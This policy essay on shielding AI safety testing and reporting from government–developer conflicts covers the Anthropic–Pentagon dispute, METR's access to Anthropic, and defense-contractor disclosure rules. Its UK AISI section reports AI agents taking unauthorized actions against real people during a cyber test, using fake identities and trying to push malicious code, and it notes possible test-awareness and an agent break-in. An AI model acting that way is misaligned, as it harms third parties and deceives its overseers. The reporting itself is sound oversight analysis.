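Michael says that when Anthropic's executives told him about the constitution Claude learns to follow, he asked, "What about our Constitution?" The D.C. Circuit majority likewise wrote, in upholding the exclusion, that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can punish a president if a weapon fails, but they have no vote over Anthropic's board.

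This argument is stronger against Anthropic's position on surveillance than against its position on autonomous weapons. Amodei doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and an aircraft maker might put a similar limit in a flight manual. His argument about surveillance rested partly on a judgment that existing law did not protect Americans well enough, and deciding what the law should protect is normally a job for Congress.

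Accountability to voters is a reason to oppose companies setting the rules, but not to oppose a statute, because Congress is also elected. If Congress passed a law restricting how officials may use safety reports, it would be limiting the government's own powers, much as it did when it told the Pentagon to consider milder measures before excluding a supplier.

Defenders of discretion can answer that Congress writes laws before it knows what the emergency will be, while a president has to deal with whatever happens. That is a good reason to give a statute an emergency exception, but it does not justify leaving officials without limits, especially as voters can't judge decisions they never hear about. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which she called lines that "deserved more deliberation than they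 got".

### Reporting as a shield

A company that discovers it has been careless and expects officials to find out could file a report the day before they do. If the law forbids penalties based on the report, the company gains protection just by filing it. A more cynical company could report every weakness it can think of, so that almost anything officials later found would already be in a protected file.

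A ban on using information *derived* from reports makes this worse, because the government must show that it learned of the problem some other way, which American prosecutors have found difficult. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under a grant of immunity, and in 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI company could make the same argument about any investigation that began after its report.

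The best reply is to distinguish two kinds of protection. Immunity from penalties for the reported failing does shield a careless company, and the aviation program limits that immunity by excluding crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. A use restriction that only keeps a report out of *unrelated* disputes protects the company much less, because regulators could still fine it for the carelessness and order the model withdrawn.

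Someone who distrusts companies may answer that disputes are rarely so unrelated. A buyer learns something important about a developer from a report that it lost control of a model. If the report were excluded from every purchasing decision, one part of the government would know of a danger and still let another part buy the product. The restriction therefore needs an exception for buyers facing the same danger, and companies and officials will argue about how far the exception goes. No federal law yet gives AI developers protection of either kind, so there is no record of how many would abuse it.

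### What pressure achieved

The repair and the new commitments that followed the June order are the best evidence that pressure works. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, however, the company kept its two restrictions and sued. Refusing may even have helped it commercially. The D.C. Circuit's April order (reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) cited evidence that Anthropic had gained from its stand, including Amodei telling employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that the app was second in the App Store.

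In June the government asked for something specific that Anthropic could supply without giving up its principles, and the company's main product stayed offline until Anthropic complied. The February demand would have required Anthropic to abandon a position it said was part of why it exists. These two cases suggest, but can't prove, that pressure is more likely to get a company to fix a faulty safeguard than to abandon a public commitment.

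Supporters of the blacklisting might say it was also meant to influence other companies, and OpenAI and xAI did move into classified work. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, said he would have reacted even more forcefully than the Pentagon did, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). But in Judge Lin's view, such a public example goes well beyond what a customer needs, because its purpose is to deter others.

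### Not buying, withdrawing and punishing

Much of the argument for state discretion becomes easier to assess once three powers are kept apart.

| | Declining to buy | Withdrawing a model | Punishing a public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper reason | The product or its terms don't suit the buyer | The model is dangerous | None |
| Who feels it | The company and one customer | Everyone who uses the model | The company, its business partners and other potential critics |
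| What should end it | Acceptable terms | A repair, or evidence that the danger is small | The company falling silent |
| Closest example in 2026 | The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude | The June export-control order | The government-wide ban and contractor boycott, as Judge Lin saw them |

Before the break, Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* made a similar distinction between canceling the contract, blacklisting the company, and compelling it to supply the military. If the Pentagon's real problem was that it could not do without Claude, compulsion would at least have addressed that, whereas blacklisting committed the military to losing Claude within months.

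The government also had ordinary tools available. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, a briefing from the law firm Venable, pointed out that the government has a standard process for suspending or debarring a contractor and did not appear to be using it. The boycott resembled the ban on contractors using equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, but Congress had explicitly authorized that ban. The government argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Judge Lin replied that existing rules stop contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a debarred company.

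American courts treat the government more leniently when it acts as a customer than when it acts as a sovereign. In disputes with contractors, they weigh the company's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations. But this leniency has limits. Judge Lin held that ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would plainly violate the First Amendment, a question on which she did not get a yes or no answer from the government's lawyer.

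It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is declining to buy from a company or punishing it, because officials seldom admit to punishment. One useful test is to ask what the company could have done to avoid the measure. In February Hegseth presented the designation as the consequence of refusing his terms. But the government later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have prevented the designation. If she was right, the designation was about more than a contract term, though the D.C. Circuit took a different view of the exclusion it reviewed.

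### Does choosing suppliers require ending safety tests?

No US official appears to have publicly claimed that a dispute over military purchasing requires ending safety testing. Trump's order to stop doing business with Anthropic comes closest, but it did not mention testing. At a conference in September, Michael said he was "glad that they fixed their issues with the rest of the government", and insisted only that the military needed software it could use "in an unconstrained way". He also said that industry-wide collaboration and engagement with the government could help reduce AI's harms. His view of military purchasing is therefore compatible with continued testing at CAISI.

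An official could still argue for stopping the tests. One who distrusts the company may suspect it of submitting a well-behaved model and releasing a different one, but that is a reason to check the released version as well. The official might also see testing as a favor, since the developer gets expert help and can advertise the result. If the government stops testing, though, the developer may release the model anyway, and the public would bear the risk.

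The shortage of skilled testers is a better argument. If CAISI can examine only a few models, it might start with the ones the government plans to use. But a model's danger to the public depends on its capabilities and how many people can use it, and a blacklisted company's model may have hundreds of millions of users.

### A severe finding during a lawsuit

Suppose CAISI tests a model two weeks before its release and finds that it can attack a power grid with little human help. The developer is suing the Pentagon over a blacklisting, and senior officials have publicly insulted the company.

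The argument for discretion is strongest when officials need to stop a release by a developer that is suing the government. They should be able to do so regardless of the lawsuit. If they hesitated because an order might look like revenge, the developer would have gained a kind of immunity by suing. Badly written rules for insulating safety cooperation from the conflict could make officials more hesitant.

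Existing law gives officials a fair amount of room to act. Under the test Judge Lin applied, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a government action, the government must prove that it *would* have done the same anyway, not merely that it could have. If CAISI had set a threshold before testing the company's model and had a record of holding rival models to it, that would be strong evidence. Insults alone would not necessarily invalidate the order, either. Judge Lin contrasted her case with an earlier one in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, found a few hostile remarks insufficient to show retaliation because the government had a legitimate national security reason for its executive order.

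Officials can also act before giving the company a hearing if the matter is urgent. The 2018 supply-chain law that the D.C. Circuit applied expressly allows this, though it requires notice as soon as practicable afterward. But a finding made before a model's release is often less urgent than it looks. If the developer agrees to hold the model back for a week, officials have time to share their evidence and hear the reply. If the developer refuses, or if thieves may already have the model, officials should act at once.

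Using the test result in the lawsuit is harder to justify, though not always wrong. Suppose the Pentagon had blacklisted the developer for fear of sabotage, and the test showed the model secretly disobeying its operators. A judge should see that evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary, because it concerns the danger in dispute. The power-grid finding, by contrast, shows that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, which justifies stopping the release but has no bearing on whether the developer would sabotage the Pentagon's systems. If government lawyers used it to make the company look bad, other developers would have a good reason not to submit models while they were suing the government.

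## The case for relying on independent and allied evaluators

The US government would remain the main recipient of what developers disclose whether or not Congress protects safety channels. Its relations with a developer can collapse within a week, as they did with Anthropic in early 2026. Some people would spread testing across private evaluators, allied governments and industry bodies. A dispute between a developer and the US government would then interrupt only part of the testing, and someone outside the dispute could judge how dangerous a model is.

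The weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic give this view some support. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, kept publishing on the company. On March 12 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and on March 26 it described how a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. METR may have done some of this work before the blacklisting, but President Trump's order applied to federal agencies, so it gave a nonprofit no reason to stop.

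| | Private evaluators | Allied institutes | Industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR | UK AISI | Frontier Model Forum |
| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to, including desks in its offices | Models before and after release, by agreement | Whatever members choose to share |
| Funding | Donations for METR, fees for commercial firms | British taxpayers | Member companies |
| Power over a developer | Publicity | Publicity and advice to British ministers | Pressure from other members |
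| What it may tell a government | Its conclusions, subject to the developer's redactions | Its findings, directly to British ministers; other governments by agreement | Whatever members agree to pass on |

### Private evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

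Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR says it takes no money from frontier labs. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Commercial evaluators are in a weaker position because they depend on fees and may lose a client by being too harsh. Irregular, for example, sells testing and auditing to AI developers and governments.

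Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research center as METR. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic. The objection about authority is probably the most damaging, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisors' access.

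Some White House officials also think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. According to Curi, critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

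An evaluator's ties to a developer matter a great deal when the developer is in conflict with the government. If METR cleared a model that officials wanted to restrict, the officials could dismiss the finding as a favor to friends. They would find it harder to dismiss a METR warning about the same model. So an evaluator with ties to a company can credibly confirm a danger, but may not be able to settle a dispute in the company's favor.

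### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of an unusually deep look inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because a developer whose models help build their successors may advance faster than everyone's safety work, including its own. Testing a finished model cannot measure that speedup, since it shows what the model can do but not how soon a better one will arrive.

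A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics on different stages of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

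METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

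Readers cannot fully check this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

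Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research would help rivals, and publishing it could worsen the problem that METR was studying. But that reason applies much less to a government official with a security clearance. An agreement could let METR show cleared officials the full report, though a developer in a dispute with that government would probably first want limits on how the government could use it. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

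Secrecy about AI risks does more damage when there is no agreed way to measure them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) makes this argument. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because accountants have settled standards for reading them. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so it is premature to talk of "verifying" a company's safety. On this view, outsiders need to see the evidence itself, because an evaluator's verdict rests on judgments that other experts might not share.

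Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is arguably more serious than the redactions, because METR could still use the redacted evidence in reaching its conclusions.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report

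METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version of the report was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said an overall acceleration above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from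 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that this might be imminent, so the timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind.

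METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, writing that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey about model use. Anthropic then gave METR deeper access, which is fairly good evidence that the company tolerates criticism. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it therefore looks weaker than it did in September. However, neither review threatened to delay a product, and METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

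### The UK AISI test of July 2026

The UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is independent of the US government but not of the British one. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including trying to insert malicious code into a real software project. The institute and the developers then had to work out in public how much of the fault lay with the models and how much with the test.

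- **July 28:** The institute's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides users' identities.
- **August 4:** The institute published an incident report, which Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, quoted at length the next day.
- **October 23:** The institute published a study of why the models had behaved this way. Anthropic published its own assessment alongside it.

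Only a week passed between detection and the first public report, so neither developer can have had long to prepare a response. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the institute named both developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models, and it attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic counted nine such runs among 43, which matches the institute's count if the tenth run was OpenAI's.

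Each side admitted some fault. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it conceded that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they still disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

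The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also found similar problems in other companies' models. A developer that expects to be in the news is more likely to trust a tester that runs the same experiments on its rivals' models.

The two sides handled this better than Anthropic and the Commerce Department handled the flaw in Fable 5, when the company had 90 minutes and only verbal evidence. But their task was easier because the institute found no evidence of real-world harm and could not take a product off the market, which meant that Anthropic mainly risked its reputation by being frank. The episode is good evidence that a developer and a foreign government can disagree over a serious finding and keep working together, but it does not show that they would if the British government were threatening to ban the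 model.

The incident also gave developers a reason to be cautious about testers. A company that supplies a model without safeguards depends on the evaluator to contain it. AISI (2026) says it has since done extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring. A developer could reasonably make such measures a condition of access.

### Whether the June order cut off British testers

The June order's ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered the UK AISI. Unless the Commerce Department gave it separate permission, the institute had no lawful access to either model for about 18 days, until the controls ended on June 30.

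The interruption had ended by late July, when the institute was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests. It is unclear how much work the institute lost in June. It could presumably keep working with older Claude models, which the order did not cover. But CAISI and the NSA probably judged Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 without a British check, even though the institute had made progress against the original safeguards before launch.

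Export orders are a serious problem for anyone who sees allied institutes as a backup. The US government can use one to shut out a foreign tester just as its own relations with a developer break down. Private American evaluators such as METR have a smaller version of the problem, since an order covering foreign nationals anywhere also covers any on their staff.

The Commerce Department could license named allied institutes in advance, or exempt them in future orders. Officials might object that in an emergency they need to stop all foreign access at once, especially if they suspect a model has leaked. That objection is weak for a close ally whose testers already handle dangerous models, but stronger for a long list of institutes with varying security. Exempting one or two institutes would preserve most of the benefit.

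### Industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members fund the Forum and decide what to tell it, so it is independent of the government but not of the developers.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modeled on the bodies through which banks and power companies warn each other of cyberattacks. Homeland Security would lead it, in collaboration with CAISI. The center would help AI companies warn each other, but a developer in conflict with the administration might hesitate to send it anything embarrassing.

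Experts want more sharing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among AI security priorities, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three contributors work for Irregular and could profit from several of the paper's other recommendations, such as more auditing, but they have less to gain from a sharing system.

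Such a system could have helped in June by passing Amazon's method to other developers, who could have tried it on their own models within days. But developers might be slow to tell competitors about a weakness, and Amazon both invested in Anthropic and sold its own models.

Congress has already encouraged this kind of sharing by restricting how governments can use the information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 barred governments from regulating companies' lawful activities using cyber threat information those companies had shared under the act. An AI version would need to define the covered information more broadly, because a model that deceives its engineers is not obviously a cyber threat.

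For now the industry relies on voluntary schemes, which the White House prefers. According to Curi, OpenAI proposed a public incident-reporting system in September, with outside auditors for complex cases, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts but objected that they were "only based on their goodwill".

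### Expertise, security and the power to compel

METR cannot replace the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose testers can draw on classified weapons knowledge. The UK AISI can consult British defense specialists but cannot count on seeing American secrets. Outside evaluators are therefore much better substitutes for government testers when the relevant expertise is mostly public, as it is for testing whether a model deceives its operators.

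Independent evaluators also create new targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May, others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But each extra evaluator that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them, which is a good reason to give deep access to a few well-protected bodies instead of many.

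No private evaluator can compel a developer to cooperate, but one that works inside the company can make it riskier to hide problems. In the earlier disclosure model, a company reports a weakness if B + dP > qC. Using the same invented figures, suppose a company in a contract dispute would gain $2 million from the government's help (B), pay a $10 million penalty if caught hiding the weakness (P), and expect a report to cost it $6 million (qC). It stays silent if the chance of being caught (d) is 20%, but reports if that chance rises above 40%. Half a dozen evaluators with access to internal tools could plausibly raise it that far.

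This works only if the evaluators can report their findings to someone outside the developer. If the developer can redact those findings and end the evaluators' access at will, their presence hardly changes d. METR can already share some of what it learns with the government, and its president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. For confidential findings, an evaluator needs written permission, agreed before any dispute begins, to warn a named official about a severe danger without first asking the developer.

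## Are safety reports used against the companies that make them? Evidence from defense contractors

Much of the disagreement over insulation is about two factual questions: how often a report hurts the company that made it, and whether companies keep quiet as a result. AI developers have too short a record to settle either, but for more than a decade American defense contractors have had to report computer break-ins to the Pentagon, which is also the customer that can drop them.

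### The Pentagon's 72-hour rule

Pentagon contracts, except those purely for off-the-shelf products, contain a clause from the department's purchasing rules (DFARS). The clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires a contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. This applies to incidents on unclassified systems that hold sensitive defense information, and to incidents that affect support that the contract designates as critical to military operations. A "potentially adverse effect" is enough to trigger the duty, so a contractor can't wait to find out whether the intruders took anything.

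The contractor then has to hand over a good deal:

- a report, filed through a Pentagon website, after checking which computers, accounts and data the intruders reached;
- any malicious software it isolates, which goes to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center and never to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract;
- copies of the affected systems, which it must keep for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon wants them;
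- further information or equipment, if the Pentagon asks for it to investigate.

Subcontractors report directly to the Pentagon and give the company above them only the report's number. A small supplier can therefore admit a break-in to the government without showing the details to the customer it depends on.

The limits on what officials may do with this information are fairly loose. The government must guard against unauthorized use or release of anything that identifies the contractor or reveals its trade secrets, but authorized releases include those to law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators, to organizations the incident may affect, and for national security purposes generally. The incident report gets less protection than the supporting files because the clause treats it as information created for the Pentagon. Officials may use and release such information for "any other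 lawful Government purpose or activity" unless another law or policy forbids it. That wording does not plainly stop an official from bringing up a report in a contract negotiation.

The contractor's main protection is in *Subpart 204.73* of the same rules, which contains the instructions to contracting officers. A reported incident "shall not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" that the contractor's security was inadequate. The officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the contractor has complied, and must then weigh the incident as part of an overall assessment. An earlier version, shown in a 2013 filing reproduced by omb.report, protected only incidents the contractor had "properly reported". The current text omits that condition, so a contractor whose report was incomplete seems to keep the protection.

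The words "by itself" leave officials broad discretion to use what they find after a report. Suppose a contractor reports a break-in and the Pentagon asks for copies of its systems. If these show that the contractor never installed protections it had promised, the officer can hold that against it, even though nobody would have looked without the report. This is probably the right rule, since a stronger one would let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting. But it means a contractor with something to hide takes a real risk by reporting.

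### Fraud cases over contractors' security

The risk comes mainly from the False Claims Act, a law against contractors who defraud the government. A company that bills the government while knowingly breaking an important contract requirement can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. According to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026), the Justice Department has used the act since 2022 against contractors with poor cybersecurity.

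Three companies settled such cases in the second half of 2026 or shortly before it:

| Company | Amount | What the government alleged | What started the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC (November) | $13 million | Between 2018 and 2024, it stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and lacked required security plans | A lawsuit by its former director of cybersecurity |
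| Honeywell Aerospace (September) | $2,042,518 | From April 2020 to December 2023, one network did not meet the required standard | A lawsuit by a former employee |
| LOGZONE (June) | $507,144 | It failed to put required protections in place under two Navy contracts | A government audit |

ILC's former cybersecurity director, Philip Root, will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. The whistleblower in the Honeywell case, Rachel Tenney, gets a similar share, $375,823, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). ILC Dover's parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it learned of ILC's problem after buying the firm in June 2024, had fixed it by that October, and settled without admitting liability.

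LOGZONE gave its own security a score of 110, the highest possible. Government assessors later gave it -170, on a scale that goes down to -203, according to the law firm Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity*. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) also traces the case to that assessment, which was a check on the company's compliance.

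Two other settlements began with whistleblowers' allegations. Mondaq's *NIST SP standards strike again* reports that a former quality-control manager sued the parts maker Swiss Automation and will receive $65,000. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes an $8.4 million settlement from May 2025 in which a company that had bought a contractor's cybersecurity business inherited its liability.

None of these five cases is known to have started with a cyber-incident report. Four started with a whistleblower and one with an audit. But five settlements are a small sample, and a public announcement gives the origin of a case without listing all the evidence investigators later used. At least one company outside this group has paid after disclosing a problem itself. In 2023 Verizon paid about $4.1 million after telling the government in writing that an internet service it sold to federal agencies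 had not fully met security requirements. The Justice Department gave Verizon credit for disclosing the problem and cooperating, which presumably reduced the amount it paid.

Verizon had disclosed that it broke a promise about its security, not that it had been hacked. The False Claims Act punishes false claims, and SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* points out that a contractor can be liable even if nobody ever attacks it. An honest contractor that gets hacked has fairly little to fear from the act. A contractor that has exaggerated its security is already liable, and hiding a break-in only helps if its staff keep quiet too. Some of them won't, because a whistleblower can receive 15% or more of the settlement. In the disclosure model introduced earlier, paying whistleblowers raises the chance of being caught.

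That reasoning should only partly reassure the Pentagon, because the contractors with the strongest reason to hide a break-in are the ones that have overstated their defenses, and these are probably also the easiest to break into. If legal exposure discourages reporting, the Pentagon may lose the reports it most needs. Neither the rule nor the settlements include a figure for how many incidents contractors failed to report. Comparing the number of reports before and after 2022 would not show whether legal exposure reduced reporting, because attackers' activity changed over the same years.

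Industry's response to a wider reporting rule may suggest what contractors worry about. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a proposed regulation that would extend 72-hour reporting to most federal contractors that handle sensitive information. An earlier draft allowed only eight hours. The Aerospace Industries Association still found 72 hours difficult and costly, and asked for 30 days. The Chamber of Commerce objected that contractors would have to report to separate contacts at each agency instead of one central office. Lawyers expect the rule to bring more False Claims Act cases, but the trade groups' objections that Starks quotes are about time, cost and paperwork. Companies may also worry about lawsuits but prefer not to say so in public.

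### Sharing failures in parts

Contractors also warn one another about bad parts through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), which grew out of an exchange of test data that the armed services set up in 1959. A member that finds a defective or counterfeit part files a report, and other members can check whether they have bought the same part. The supplier can respond before the report goes out.

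For a long time companies filed far fewer reports than they could have. In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported finding about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the defense supply chain, and concluded that companies had not reported the vast majority to the Pentagon or criminal investigators. Members of the exchange had filed only 271 reports with it in 2009 and 2010. This is much better evidence of underreporting than anything available on cyber incidents, because the committee had collected the cases itself and could compare them with the reports. It does not show how much of the underreporting came from fear of liability. Some companies may simply have returned the parts and done nothing more.

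Meanwhile, Congress had used the defense authorization act for 2012 to require contractors to report suspected counterfeit electronics to the exchange within 60 days. In return, a company could not face civil liability *on the basis of the report* if it had made a reasonable effort to establish that the part was suspect. This mostly helps a company whose supplier might sue it for damaging the supplier's name, and does not excuse the company for having put a counterfeit part in a missile.

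Reporting can also save the contractor money. The Pentagon normally does not reimburse contractors for replacing counterfeit parts, but it makes an exception if the contractor has an approved system for detecting them, bought the parts from a suitable source and gave timely notice. A purchasing rule that took effect in December 2019 extended the reporting duty to other agencies' contractors and to serious defects in widely used parts. The protection from lawsuits still covers only counterfeit electronics under defense contracts, so it would not apply to a company that reports a cracked valve.

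The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeits between fiscal years 2011 and 2015, most of them from contractors. That is about 105 a year, compared with roughly 135 a year in the period the Senate committee examined. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but if they are, a legal duty to report combined with protection from lawsuits did not produce a lasting rise in reports.

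Agencies and contractors told GAO that attention from Congress had increased reporting in 2011 and 2012, and that later numbers fell partly because companies had become better at avoiding counterfeits. They may be right, but GAO also found problems unrelated to liability. The Pentagon was not checking whether its own agencies reported, and nobody had set a standard for how much evidence a reporter needed before filing. Congress imposed the duty to report and granted the protection from liability in the same law, so we can't separate their effects using these figures.

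### The wider cyber-sharing laws

Outside defense contracting, the main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. The act bars the government from regulating companies with what they share, as mentioned earlier, and limits officials to using it for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting espionage and identity theft. These limits are much closer than the Pentagon's clause to the use restriction that supporters of insulation want for AI.

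But the act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions attached to funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension lasts until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

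Almost nobody objects to the act itself. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress in November to renew it for ten years, and senior Trump administration cyber officials also want a straightforward extension. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defense bill includes the ten-year renewal but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the past conduct of CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency.

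The senior Democrat on the committee, Gary Peters, accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials. Paul could answer that an agency that once pressured companies should not have a protected channel to them without limits on what it may say. Either way, he is using a law that protects one kind of cooperation as leverage in a dispute over another. A law protecting AI safety channels could be held up in the same way, particularly if Congress wrote it to expire.

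The best available evidence of how the lapses in protection affected sharing comes from Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting or increasing their sharing. This is his impression and is not based on a count.

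It also fits two different explanations. Companies may share because it helps them, and the legal protection may matter less than the business groups claim. Or they may have expected Congress to restore the protection quickly. Peters had introduced a bill that would have covered the first gap retroactively, which gave companies some reason to continue. A company that already has staff, agreements and habits built around sharing will probably keep sharing through a lapse of weeks, but the same lapse might deter a company that is still deciding whether to start.

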